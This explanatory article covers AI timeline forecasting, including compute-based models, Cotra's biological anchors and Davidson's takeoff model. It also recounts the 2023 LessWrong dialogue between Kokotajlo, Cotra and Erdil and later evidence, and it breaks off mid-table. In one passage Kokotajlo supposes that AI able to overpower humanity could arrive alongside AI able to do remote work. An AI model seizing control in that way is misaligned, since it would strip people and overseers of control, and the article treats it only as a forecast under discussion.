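# Moderated written dialogues between AI timeline forecasters

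## What do AI timeline modellers argue about, and what do their models say?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of artificial intelligence will arrive. Some forecasters ask about transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Others ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, though their definitions differ. Since 2021, forecasters have argued over their timelines in moderated written dialogues, many of them on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. The participants type to one another, a moderator asks questions, and the transcript goes online. In one, Habryka's *AI Timelines* of 10 November 2023, three forecasters who had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject gave median dates 4, 13 and 40 years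 away for the same event.

A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of happening. It is only one point on the probability distribution they should ideally give. Two forecasters can share a median of 2050 while one gives the event a 2% chance of happening within five years and the other gives it 20%. That difference would matter far more than the shared median to anyone deciding what to prepare for this year.

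Forecasters who agree on the data can still disagree about when transformative AI will arrive. It would be the first event of its kind, so there are no past cases to calculate a frequency from. Forecasters have to choose a model of how AI develops, supply inputs that in some cases nobody knows to within a factor of a thousand, and then decide how much to trust the result.

### Forecasting from computation

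The models behind most of these arguments treat computing power, or "compute", as the limiting input. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary of the best-known model of this kind, gives some reasons. Many neural network designs worked well only decades after they were invented, once researchers could give them more compute. AI systems also improve in a fairly regular way as their training runs grow. And compute can be measured in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ of them.

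The method runs as follows.

1. Estimate how many FLOP it would take to train transformative AI with today's algorithms.
2. Project how much money developers will spend on their largest training run, and how many FLOP a dollar will buy. Multiplying the two gives the largest affordable run in each year.
3. Project algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach the same result with less computation and so lowers the requirement year by year.
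4. Find the year in which the affordable run first reaches the requirement.

Forecasters often fold the third step into the second and speak of "effective compute": an algorithm twice as efficient counts as twice the compute.

In an invented example, the largest training run today costs $100 million and uses 10²⁵ FLOP. Spending on the largest run grows a hundredfold over ten years, to $10 billion, and then stops growing because nobody can pay more. Every decade, a dollar buys ten times as much computation as before, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a tenth. Forecaster A thinks transformative AI would take 10³¹ FLOP with today's algorithms, while Forecaster B thinks it would take 10³⁵.

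| Years from now | Largest affordable run (FLOP) | Needed, on A's estimate | Needed, on B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10³¹ | 10³⁵ |
| 10 | 10²⁸ | 10³⁰ | 10³⁴ |
| 20 | 10²⁹ | **10²⁹** | 10³³ |
| 30 | 10³⁰ | 10²⁸ | 10³² |
| 40 | 10³¹ | 10²⁷ | **10³¹** |

A's lines cross after 20 years and B's after 40. The two agree completely about money, chips and algorithms but differ by four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) on one other input, which is not an unusual disagreement in this field. Without the spending ceiling, the lines would cross after 15 and 25 years, because the gap would keep closing by four orders of magnitude a decade instead of slowing to two.

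A real forecast uses a probability distribution for the requirement instead of a single value. The share of the distribution below the effective compute available in, say, 2040 is the probability that somebody could afford the training run by then. This forecasts only when the computation becomes affordable, and building the system and putting it to use may take longer.

### The biological anchors report

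Ajeya Cotra produced the standard example at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving. She worked on it from about May 2019 to July 2020 and posted it on LessWrong that September as a draft, warning in *Draft report on AI timelines* that its conclusions did not reflect the foundation's institutional view. The first step is the difficult one, because nobody has trained a transformative model. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* ("TAI" is transformative AI), Cotra (2020) therefore turned to the human brain, the one existing example of general intelligence, and asked how much computation had gone into making it. That question has several defensible answers, so she worked out six, the "anchors", and gave each a weight.

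| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A model somewhat larger than the brain, with feedback after about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As for the short horizon, but with feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
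| Neural network, long horizon | As for the short horizon, but with feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% went to the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

One anchor multiplies the brain's computation, perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, by the roughly 10⁹ seconds it takes to reach its peak, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised that by three orders of magnitude, partly because existing machines needed far more experience than people to learn the same thing. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds of animal history by 10²⁵ FLOP a second to get 10⁴¹ FLOP, assuming that the average ancestor was about as intelligent as a nematode worm.

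The three neural network anchors, which carry most of the weight, use a formula:

training FLOP = (FLOP per subjective second) × (horizon length in subjective seconds) × (number of horizons)

A subjective second is the time a model needs to process what a person takes in during one second. Cotra's central guess for the first term was 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain. The third term is in effect the number of training examples, and it rises with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. Horizon length is how long an AI must act on a task before it learns whether it did well. Predicting the next word gives feedback at once, whereas running a company may take months or years to show results. Horizon length is a multiplier in the formula, so training with a horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times more computation.

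Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. The case for a long horizon starts from the premise that a transformative model must learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Ordinary training is much less efficient, so researchers would have to train a model to be a good learner. Evolution selected human learners over generations, which suggests that comparing learners may take months or years of experience. The case for a short horizon is that a model that has learned to predict text may already have most of the concepts it needs for longer tasks, and so need only a little extra training. People can also reward promising steps without waiting for the outcome, or break a long decision into short pieces of reasoning. Cotra initially leaned towards a long horizon but ended up very unsure. She thought that differing intuitions about the horizon explained much of the disagreement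 over timelines among the people she had talked to.

Cotra also took into account that no company had yet built transformative AI. AlphaStar, a program that DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft, had used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. If a training run of that size, or one a few orders of magnitude larger, were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have done it already. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and gave less weight to those up to 10²⁷, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability.

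Epoch AI lists her assumptions for the remaining steps. Algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years, until it has fallen a millionfold. From 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the richest country's GDP. Together, these rates increase effective compute tenfold about every two and a half years. At that pace, it takes about 18 years to cover the seven orders of magnitude between the short-horizon and long-horizon medians, and longer once the trends reach their limits.

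The resulting probability of transformative AI was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision. She also ran the same model, using the same evidence, with conservative and aggressive settings. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was 2% on the conservative settings, 18% on her best guess and 45% on the aggressive ones, and the conservative median was 2090, about four decades later than her best-guess median.

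Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, rejected the approach outright in 2021, arguing that the computation biology used is no guide to what an unknown algorithm will need. Later critics have been more concerned with why the forecast date was so late. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, concluded in his February 2026 essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the premises had held up well but the conclusion was about twenty years too late. He put most of the blame on algorithmic progress. He told a sceptical reader in the comments that only one study of its speed existed when Cotra was writing, and that the study's figure was far too low. The reader was not persuaded, arguing that Cotra's own update two years later had shortened the forecast through about five other changes, so the model had always had room for an earlier date. *Contra Alexander's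 Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* instead attributes the error to the compute requirement, which was the hard part of the problem and what the anchors were meant to supply.

These diagnoses are hard to separate because a requirement that is too high and algorithmic progress that is too slow both make the forecast date later. In any given year, the model compares affordable compute with the requirement divided by algorithmic gains. This arithmetic does not depend on the biology. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the three forecasters in the 2023 dialogue, kept Cotra's framework but used his own estimate of the requirement. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* also combines spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress with a requirement, which it derives from the measured performance of language models.

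### Davidson's takeoff model

Cotra's 2020 calculation assumes that chips and algorithms improve at set rates, regardless of who improves them. Her colleague Tom Davidson dropped that assumption in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AGI, which he defines as AI that could automate all of them and work as well as a human professional.

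In the model, more effective compute lets AI perform a larger share of tasks, including some of the research on chips and algorithms. This speeds up that research, which makes effective compute grow faster still. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* summarises Davidson's prediction as about three years from 20% to 100% of tasks, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

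In the invented example, such a loop might double the pace of algorithmic progress starting in year 10, from one order of magnitude a decade to two. A's date would then move from year 20 to about year 17, and B's from year 40 to year 30. The dates would move further in Davidson's model, because the pace would keep rising. Given the same compute requirement, a forecaster who thinks half-capable AI can speed up research substantially will get earlier dates than one who doubts it.

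### The three forecasters, and what they were looking for

By November 2023, all three participants had worked with these models. Cotra was still at Open Philanthropy, and her median forecast had moved from 2050 to about 2040.

Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI and had written most of the explanation of the framework in Davidson's announcement, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. He told the others that in 2020 he had compared about half a dozen approaches, including polls of AI scientists and extrapolations of world economic output, and had found Cotra's the best. He also wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 scenario that described year by year how he expected AI to develop, before ChatGPT existed. In it, companies combine language models into elaborate "bureaucracies", and investors put a lot of money into apps that do not quite work. Acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic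 told him at the time that it seemed about right. In the dialogue, Cotra said Kokotajlo was one of a small group whose recorded views in 2020 had been more correct than hers, both on how transformative AI would be built and on how fast things would move.

Ege Erdil was a researcher at Epoch, now Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Epoch had programmed Davidson's model and run its simulations (Epoch AI, *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*). Erdil was working on newer versions of the model. He trusted such models less than the other two forecasters did, and his timeline was by far the longest. The moderator, Oliver Habryka, runs LessWrong.

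Habryka wanted to find their cruxes. A crux is a belief that would change someone's conclusion if it changed, and most disputed points are not cruxes. Forecasters A and B might argue all afternoon about whether spending will peak at $10 billion or $20 billion, though settling it would move each of their dates by only a year and a half. But if B came to accept A's compute requirement, B's date would move by twenty years. Finding a crux also helps both sides decide which evidence to watch for, which is useful when the event may be decades away.

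## How was the November 2023 dialogue run, and what was each person asked?

Habryka and his three guests used a writing tool that LessWrong had opened to its users weeks earlier. The idea went back to the MIRI Conversations of 2021, in which people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and elsewhere argued about key questions in AI. They typed mostly on Discord, a chat service, and someone then had to make the logs fit LessWrong's editor. Ruby (2023), in *[New LW Feature] “Debates”*, announced a replacement on 1 April 2023. Participants would argue on LessWrong itself, either live or in private until they were ready to publish, and readers could comment on individual replies.

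The first debate was between two language models, GPT-4 and Claude+. Ruby told Claude+ to defend a proposal for supervising AI and GPT-4 to attack it, and became suspicious when Claude+ conceded much of the case within a few exchanges. One reader, who had taken the feature for an April Fool's joke, objected that people in a debate try to win. Another suggested the word "dialogue" instead, and the site relaunched the feature that autumn as Dialogues.

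### How people write a dialogue

*Announcing Dialogues* describes an editor modelled on Google Docs. One user opens a dialogue and invites the others, and they all write in the same draft and can see each other's text as they type. Two people may draft replies at once, and one may start answering a message before the other has finished writing it, as long as the other posts first. Edits to a co-author's words appear as suggestions that the co-author can accept or reject. The participants can publish after three or four exchanges and continue in public, or never publish.

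In his advice for the announcement, Habryka suggested starting with a summary of an old disagreement when talking to someone you know well, and with questions when talking to a stranger. He had gotten the best results when both people typed at the same time, because they then responded more closely to each other's confusions.

The drawback is that all the messages appear in a single column. Several readers of the announcement asked for a branching format, since a person who makes five points in one message may get five replies, each of which may lead to more. The timelines dialogue has this problem in places. Cotra's answer to the opening question appears well after the other two had answered and begun arguing about their answers, and for a while the messages alternate between two conversations.

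LessWrong promoted the feature heavily. At one in-person event, 10 to 15 people produced six dialogues. *Online Dialogues Party* (2023) invited everyone else to a four-hour session on 5 November, with prizes for the "spookiest" and "least wrong" dialogues. The timelines dialogue appeared five days later. LessWrong then added a matching service, which its *dialogue format* page dates to 16 November. According to *New LessWrong feature*, users ticked the names of people they would like to talk to, and could see who had ticked them only if the interest was mutual. A matched pair filled in a short form about topics and format. The team hoped to reproduce conference hallway conversations, which are seldom written down for others to read.

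Some users disliked the secrecy. One said an anonymous notification was more annoying than a direct message would have been, and another would not approach any of the suggested partners because they all seemed too expert. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, also adopted the format that month and invited its users to find partners for Donation Debate Week.

Only 20% of respondents to the site's 2023 user survey knew how to use the feature, according to a prediction-market question about the 2024 survey. By March 2024 the button had moved from the site's main menu to individual users' profiles, and a later comment directs people to a separate Dialogues page. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the feature is used now.

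### The two questions

Habryka did not need a matching service. He knew that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil still disagreed after long study, so he invited them to spend three hours writing to one another about why. He fixed two questions beforehand:

- The remote-work question: in what year could AI replace 99% of the fully remote jobs of 2023?
- The energy question: in what year will humanity, or its descendants, consume 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023?

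Both questions are operationalisations, meaning they make a vague question, here how soon AI will be "a really big deal", precise enough to forecast and later check. Habryka took the wording of the remote-work question from a slide deck Cotra had shared. He told the participants that neither question came close to capturing the risk from AI, and he guessed that most people would give later dates for both than if asked simply how long their timelines were. He still thought the questions would bring out most of the differences between the three participants and confirm that they really disagreed.

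Having everyone answer the same question mattered because forecasters can appear to disagree about dates when they have different events in mind. Cotra suspected that Kokotajlo generally preferred to talk about a weaker endpoint than she did, but she noted that the shared question mostly resolved this, though perhaps not entirely. Later in the session, she and Erdil both said they had little use for the term "AGI" because they expected AI to satisfy some definitions of it well before others.

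Each participant supplied a probability distribution for each question. Habryka published the curves at the top of the dialogue, with a warning that they were very rough and especially unreliable at the extremes. These were the medians for the remote-work question:

| Forecaster | Median, in years from November 2023 | Year mentioned in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 | 2027 |
| Cotra | 13 | 2037 |
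| Erdil | 40 | about 2065 |

The participants also gave other points on their distributions. Cotra put 25% on Kokotajlo's median scenario or something faster, and 15% on Erdil's or something slower. Erdil thought there was a one-in-three chance that the wait would exceed 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 175. When Kokotajlo pressed him to justify a median in the 2060s, Erdil said he was essentially reporting the betting odds he would accept on intuition. His 40-year median is therefore the middle of a very wide range, and he was not claiming to know of anything that would happen around 2065.

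The energy question is about what happens after AI becomes capable. A thousandfold increase in energy use is about ten doublings. A reader commented that the fastest doubling so far took 18 years, from 1960 to 1978, and gave the thousandfold increase less than a 0.1% chance of happening within 10 to 20 years. At one doubling every 18 years, ten doublings would take about 180 years and finish shortly after 2200. Erdil, the most cautious of the three, gave a median of 2177, which would require energy use to double about every 15 years for a century and a half, faster than it has ever doubled.

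Much earlier dates require an economy that grows far faster than any human one. Commenters who defended those dates argued that vastly superhuman AI could design such an economy, powered by fusion or by enormous solar collectors in space. It made sense to ask about energy separately because someone could expect AI to take over all remote work in 2030 and still reject that argument.

In the end, the participants hardly discussed the energy question. Erdil said at the start that he distrusted arguments with wild conclusions, and that this mattered especially for that question. Kokotajlo thought such distrust was a poor guide to the truth. He did not see how to make progress on that disagreement and suggested discussing remote work instead. Erdil agreed, and they never properly returned to energy.

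### Why "automatable" does not mean "automated"

The remote-work question is about when AI could replace the jobs, not when employers will have replaced them. Cotra read it this way during the session, when she gave a probability that "drop-in replacements" would exist, whether or not anybody had rolled them out. On this reading, AI could reach the milestone while most remote workers still had their jobs.

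It is still a demanding milestone. One reader suggested testing it against software projects that take a reasonably skilled engineer a week. The reader conceded that such projects might make up less than 1% of remote work, but argued that jobs needing at least that much ability surely make up more than 1%, so an AI that could not finish such a project would fall short of 99%.

Another reader noticed that Kokotajlo's curves put the energy milestone about four years after the remote-work milestone. The reader had assumed that on Kokotajlo's view everything would happen more or less at once, and asked what would take four years. Kokotajlo replied by separating four events and giving his best guess at their order:

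1. AI could do 99% of the remote work of 2023.
2. AI could overpower humanity.
3. AI could do 99% of all the work of 2023, including physical work.
4. AI actually does 99% of that work.

He expected the first three in the same year, possibly the same month, and the fourth some time later. He reasoned that overpowering humanity would probably take a general-purpose agent capable of difficult original research, and that such an agent could already do the remote jobs. It would not need the sophisticated robots that physical work requires, and it certainly would not need to have actually replaced everyone in the economy.

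Kokotajlo's date of 2027 was therefore much more alarming than a forecast about office work might sound. He was saying that AI might be able to seize control at about the same time, before most people had seen much change in their jobs. A forecaster who expects a longer gap between the first two events could give the same date and be much less worried.

### Three hours of writing

Habryka began by asking each participant to guess which of their own beliefs the other two would most dispute. Their answers showed how well they understood one another's views.

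Kokotajlo said he did not yet understand Erdil's views well enough to say where they would disagree. He expected to disagree with Cotra about how much computation transformative AI would need, and he gave two reasons why his figure was lower than hers. Cotra replied that she now agreed with both reasons, though she still expected more obstacles than he did. They soon agreed that they had the same qualitative picture but differed over the quantities.

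To keep the discussion focused, Habryka then asked to look for cruxes between Kokotajlo and Cotra before going into the disagreement with Erdil. This took up roughly the first half of the dialogue. In an interim summary at the end of that half, Habryka identified one main theme, the amount of practical detail that people must sort out before an AI system becomes useful, and said it was unclear how much of the gap in forecast dates this explained.

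Cotra added that it might be hard to get further because, although it is easy to find a reason for a difference the size of theirs, it is difficult to show that the reason is a good one. She gave 25% to a scenario that Kokotajlo put at about 50%. Her odds were 1 to 3 and his were about 1 to 1, so evidence three times as likely to turn up if the scenario is true as if it is false would move her to his position. Two careful people can easily differ by that much in how they read a large and messy body of evidence.

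Kokotajlo proposed several ways to continue:

- He could describe AGI arriving very soon, perhaps in December 2024 or in 2026, and the others could say which steps they found least likely.
- Someone else could describe what they would try to build by 2030 if they ran a major AI company and wanted AGI as soon as possible. They could then argue about what it would be able to do. To save time, they could use an existing essay by Jacob Steinhardt about the language models of 2030 instead.
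- Cotra or Erdil could describe 2035 coming and going without AGI, although nothing had held up AI research.

Cotra expected the first option to achieve little, because she would probably find Kokotajlo's story plausible and just give it a probability two to five times smaller than his. Erdil wrote out his median future, which was close to the third option, and Kokotajlo and Cotra questioned him about it. Near the end, Kokotajlo did write his fast scenario, in six stages, and all three forecasters gave their probability of AGI by 2027 at each stage.

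By then they were short of time. Habryka posted a closing summary, all three gave it a thumbs-up, and Cotra left.

### What the moderator did

Besides asking questions, Habryka often guessed at what a participant believed and let them correct him. For example, he suggested that Erdil relied on broad rules of thumb, such as stock investors' apparent lack of interest in AGI. Erdil said he gave stock prices little weight because it is hard to know what they would look like if investors did expect AGI, and then explained what he did rely on. Habryka restated that explanation in his own words, and Erdil called the restatement basically right and added a caveat.

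At another point, Habryka guessed that Cotra thought AI would very likely learn to apply its skills to quite unfamiliar tasks within a decade. She was unsure and leaned slightly towards no, which surprised him. The correction was useful because it showed that she was closer to Erdil on this point than her forecast dates would suggest.

Habryka also asked how far the forecasts allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. Models based on computation usually leave this out, and he wanted to know whether unstated assumptions about it were dividing the three. Kokotajlo had assumed a delay of no more than a year. Cotra saw deliberate slowing as one of many things that delay any important technology, most of which have little to do with fear of catastrophe. Erdil thought it could matter but worried more about factors he had not thought of. None of them thought it explained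 much of their disagreement, so they moved on.

Habryka sometimes played the sceptic. He asked why AI systems that work as engineers would help much if progress in AI came mainly from using more computation. He warned that he might be attacking a straw man, and he partly was. Erdil answered that better algorithms had probably been doubling effective compute about once a year, and the other two agreed. Kokotajlo was much more specific in his reply to Habryka, saying that his own team at OpenAI could go about ten times faster with the kind of AI engineer he had in mind. Cotra partly sided with Habryka, saying that a tenfold speed-up is a lot to ask.

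Habryka suggested that Kokotajlo and Cotra might differ mainly over whether AGI would arrive before the compute overhang ran out, meaning the room to scale up training quickly by buying more of the chips already available. Kokotajlo agreed that they differed on this but said the reasons were the ones they were already discussing. If so, the overhang is not a separate crux, but it does affect how far apart their dates are. A forecaster who thinks the overhang is just enough to reach AGI will give a date within a few years, while one who thinks it falls slightly short will give a later date, because AGI would require new factories and better chips. Habryka concluded that the curves might make the two forecasters look further apart than they were.

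### What the session did not measure

The three participants drew their distributions before they started writing, and the published dialogue contains no second set, so we can't tell whether anyone's median moved during those three hours, or in which direction. Asking for the distributions again at the end would have taken a few minutes. The probabilities they gave for Kokotajlo's scenario don't show whether their views changed, because those concern what each participant would believe if certain things happened later.

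The participants came away understanding one another better, and the summary that all three approved is evidence of that. Habryka also wrote a longer summary and placed it above the dialogue, where most readers will begin. The two summaries differ on one point. Habryka wrote that a large improvement in AI's ability to carry skills over to new tasks would move all three towards earlier dates, but according to the approved summary, Kokotajlo did not consider this a crux.

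The circumstances limited the dialogue in two other ways. Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI made him reluctant to detail how researchers might overcome the weaknesses of current algorithms, so the others had to take part of his case on trust. The participants were also typing live, which left them little time to look things up. Erdil cited reports that GPT-4 could not play noughts and crosses. When someone asked whether the version that could process images did any better, he pointed to a stranger's post on Twitter and said he had not checked. In the comments, one reader posted a game that GPT-4 had played competently, and another had spent about an hour trying and failing to make it play optimally.

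### Reception

LessWrong's curators recommended the dialogue to the whole site. The curator who wrote the notice liked that it started with specific questions and numbers, and appreciated the summary because dialogues can be hard to get through. The curator also valued hearing from Erdil. Their own timelines had shortened over the previous few years, largely because of Cotra's and Kokotajlo's work, and they rarely heard people around them argue that important pieces might be missing.

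The comments were mostly appreciative, and several readers argued with Kokotajlo about what AI still lacked. The harshest critic thought most of the effort was wasted. This reader believed that comparisons with the human brain set no useful limit on the computation required, and that the participants should have discussed how the first AGI would work. For that reason, the reader trusted Kokotajlo's forecast most. Settling even that narrower question may have needed a few weeks of such discussion, but over a later dinner Kokotajlo and Erdil found a dated prediction on which they clearly disagreed, something they had not managed in the session.

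MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, linked to the dialogue from its 2024 strategy curriculum, and the philosopher Toby Ord was still linking to it in March 2026. In early 2025, a reviewer in LessWrong's annual review of older posts wrote that most of the considerations in the dialogue were still relevant, and Cotra agreed. The reviewer suspected that its most important effect might be the scenario exercise, which Kokotajlo had improvised near the end and had since repeated several times. Kokotajlo reported that participants got more out of having to write down their own median scenario than out of the discussion that followed.

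## How much computing power is needed, and can AI-assisted research replace it?

Kokotajlo expected transformative AI to need a few orders of magnitude less training computation than Cotra did. He gave two reasons in Habryka's dialogue: he had become much less enthusiastic about comparisons with the human brain, and he thought AI could learn long tasks after training mostly on short ones. The second reason can change a forecast substantially, because Cotra's 2020 formula multiplies by horizon length and her report gave more weight to medium and long horizons than to short ones.

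### What long tasks cost

Kokotajlo gave the example of a model that trains first on 100 trillion data points, predicting only the next moment for each, and then on 100 million tasks that each last a million seconds, or about twelve days. If each prediction counts as one second of experience, the short training takes 10¹⁴ seconds. The long tasks take 10⁸ × 10⁶ = 10¹⁴ seconds, so they double the total.

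He contrasted this with Cotra's medium-horizon case. As he remembered it, that case also mixed short and long training, but the average data point lasted between 10,000 and a million seconds. An average that long multiplies the total by 10,000 or more. The last column below uses Cotra's central guess of 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second.

| Training | Data points | Total seconds | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
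| Short predictions only | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10³⁰ |
| Kokotajlo's mixture | 10¹⁴ short, 10⁸ long | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Medium horizon on average | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | 10³⁴ to 10³⁶ |

Kokotajlo's mixture has one twelve-day task for every million predictions. He thought this would probably be enough, perhaps after a few years of tinkering. Whether he was right depends on how much of the skill needed for a long task a model has already learned from prediction, which the arithmetic doesn't measure.

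By 2023 Cotra mostly agreed. In 2019 and 2020 she had seen language models plus tinkering as one of several routes to transformative AI, another of which included intensively training models to learn new skills efficiently. She now considered language models plus tinkering the default route, and this was the biggest change in her updated forecast. Kokotajlo had assumed that Davidson's feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, had moved her more. Cotra replied that the two changes were connected. She had wanted long-horizon training mainly to produce AI that learns very new things quickly. If the first big effect of AI is to speed up AI research, developers can train it specifically for that work, and it won't need much of that ability.

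Kokotajlo and Cotra still disagreed about how far GPT-4 was from a system that could work like a remote OpenAI engineer thinking at ten times human speed. Kokotajlo did not believe the gap was ten years and four orders of magnitude of training computation. Four orders of magnitude seemed roughly right to Cotra. She pointed out that this was less than two GPT generations, and that since 2020 she had repeatedly expected impressive laboratory results to become economically valuable sooner than they did.

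Besides weak in-context learning, Cotra worried about AI systems that fail on strange or hostile inputs. Five to ten years earlier, computer vision had seemed good enough for self-driving cars except in rare situations. Covering those situations took considerably larger models and a lot of work on the cars. Kokotajlo answered that AI agents can make errors as long as they notice them and recover. Cotra agreed but was not convinced that agents would be able to do this within four years.

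Erdil thought even more computing power would be needed. He did not think 10³⁰ FLOP would be enough for AI that could replace people at most tasks. He expected the largest training runs to reach 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ FLOP within five to ten years and then run into supply limits.

### What reinforcement learning has shown since

Reasoning models, which appeared in September 2024, provided a test of the horizon dispute. Developers pretrain these models to predict text, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful attempts. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and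 o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

This favours Kokotajlo. The comparison does not show how much computation the reinforcement learning took, but cost limits how much it could have been. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, so a further stage costing 10,000 times as much would have come to more than a trillion dollars, and nobody spent anything like that on o3. If developers now use about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the total has doubled, as in Kokotajlo's example.

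The o3 model was part of a wider trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability metrics and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. METR, an organisation that tests what AI can do on its own, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that the time horizon doubled every seven months until the middle of 2024 and every four months after that. By July 2026 the best models were often completing tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. Kokotajlo's long tasks were more than ten times longer.

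Part of Cotra's original worry still applies, however. METR's tasks are mostly well-specified programming, and Wiblin reports that the amount of feedback available seems to be the best predictor of where AI improves fastest. Programmers can run their code every few minutes to see whether it works. Cotra's horizon length is the wait for feedback, so a twenty-hour programming job with constant testing may still have a short horizon. Success at such jobs, though good evidence about programming, is weak evidence about work such as running a company.

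By 2026 Kokotajlo was estimating the requirement from task length instead of from the brain. He now works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its model includes an estimate of the time horizon an AI would need before a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he lowered his median estimate from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The new method uses much more relevant evidence than the nematode worms of the evolution anchor. But the requirement is still largely a matter of judgement if one impressive model can cut it by two thirds.

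### The compute overhang

There was a compute overhang in 2023 because developers had spent little compared with what they could raise. Cotra described companies moving from small sums to substantial ones, and expected a single training run to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years. She gave a 25% chance that AI able to replace 99% of remote jobs would exist by then. After that, she thought, computation would still drive progress but would grow more slowly, because the whole chip supply chain would have to expand. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that AGI would come before the overhang ran out.

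One reader of Habryka's dialogue compared a budget of tens of billions of dollars with GPT-4's $100 million or more and got a factor of about 300, or two and a half orders of magnitude. Four years of algorithmic progress at Erdil's proposed rate of one doubling a year would contribute another factor of 16, for a total of about 3.7 orders of magnitude. Another reader estimated that the remaining period of rapid scaling would add three to four orders of magnitude of effective compute over three to five years, but doubted there was enough useful text to train on.

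Cotra thought the gap between GPT-4 and the remote engineer was about four orders of magnitude of compute. The sprint would therefore end at almost exactly the amount she thought was needed, so small changes in her estimate moved her forecast a lot. Each extra order of magnitude takes about one year during the sprint, and two and a half years or more afterwards, at the rates in her 2020 model. Someone who is unsure of the requirement by a few orders of magnitude in either direction should therefore expect AGI either within a few years or at some point in a long period after that.

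Reaching AGI by spending more on training also affects what it costs to run. The reader who calculated the factor of 300 applied it to GPT-4's prices and got about $200 for an hour of work. Someone replied in the same thread that only part of the extra computation makes the model larger. The rest goes into training on more data, which doesn't make the model more expensive to run. By this estimate, an hour would cost about $15. The same person added that companies would gladly pay far more for an engineer who works at five to a hundred times human speed.

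The chip market in 2026 fits Cotra's description of how a sprint ends. Wiblin reports that the world's available computing power is tripling every year, while the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only 20% a year. The price of computation had fallen by about 30% a year for a decade. But the rent for an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026, as buyers competed for chips that factories could not produce fast enough.

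The rapid growth in computing power was not over, however. It can keep tripling as long as chipmakers can devote more of their output to AI and get more from each machine. AI companies' revenue was also growing fast enough to help pay for it. Cotra's 25% estimate covers a period that runs until late 2027, so nobody can yet say whether she or Kokotajlo was closer.

### Do faster engineers help when chips are the limit?

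If the money runs out before AGI arrives, the remaining progress has to come from better algorithms. Erdil had responded to Habryka's doubts about AI engineers by citing his estimate that algorithms provide one doubling a year. He said this looked unimpressive only because developers were adding computation much faster. Habryka replied that he had been treating one doubling a year as not very much. Over ten years, that rate amounts to a factor of about 1,000.

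Kokotajlo credited algorithms with roughly half of all progress. This is not quite consistent with Erdil's estimate, which he had also endorsed, because algorithms account for less than half if computation is growing much faster than algorithmic efficiency. He may have been counting improvements that don't reduce the computation needed for training, such as better ways of turning a trained model into a useful product.

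The share matters because Kokotajlo's tenfold speed-up applied only to algorithmic progress. He did not expect AI engineers to get hold of chips any faster. If algorithms supply a share *s* of the growth in effective compute, and algorithmic progress becomes *k* times faster, the overall pace is multiplied by

(1 − *s*) + *s* × *k*

If *k* is 10, overall progress becomes 5.5 times faster when *s* is one half and four times faster when *s* is one third. Habryka was right that ten times the engineering does not bring AGI ten times sooner, but either speedup would greatly change a forecast.

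A hypothetical example shows how this interacts with the overhang. Suppose AGI requires four orders of magnitude more effective compute, or about 13 doublings. The table shows how long that would take at different rates of progress.

| Growth in computing power | Algorithms double once a year | Algorithms double ten times a year |
|---|---|---|
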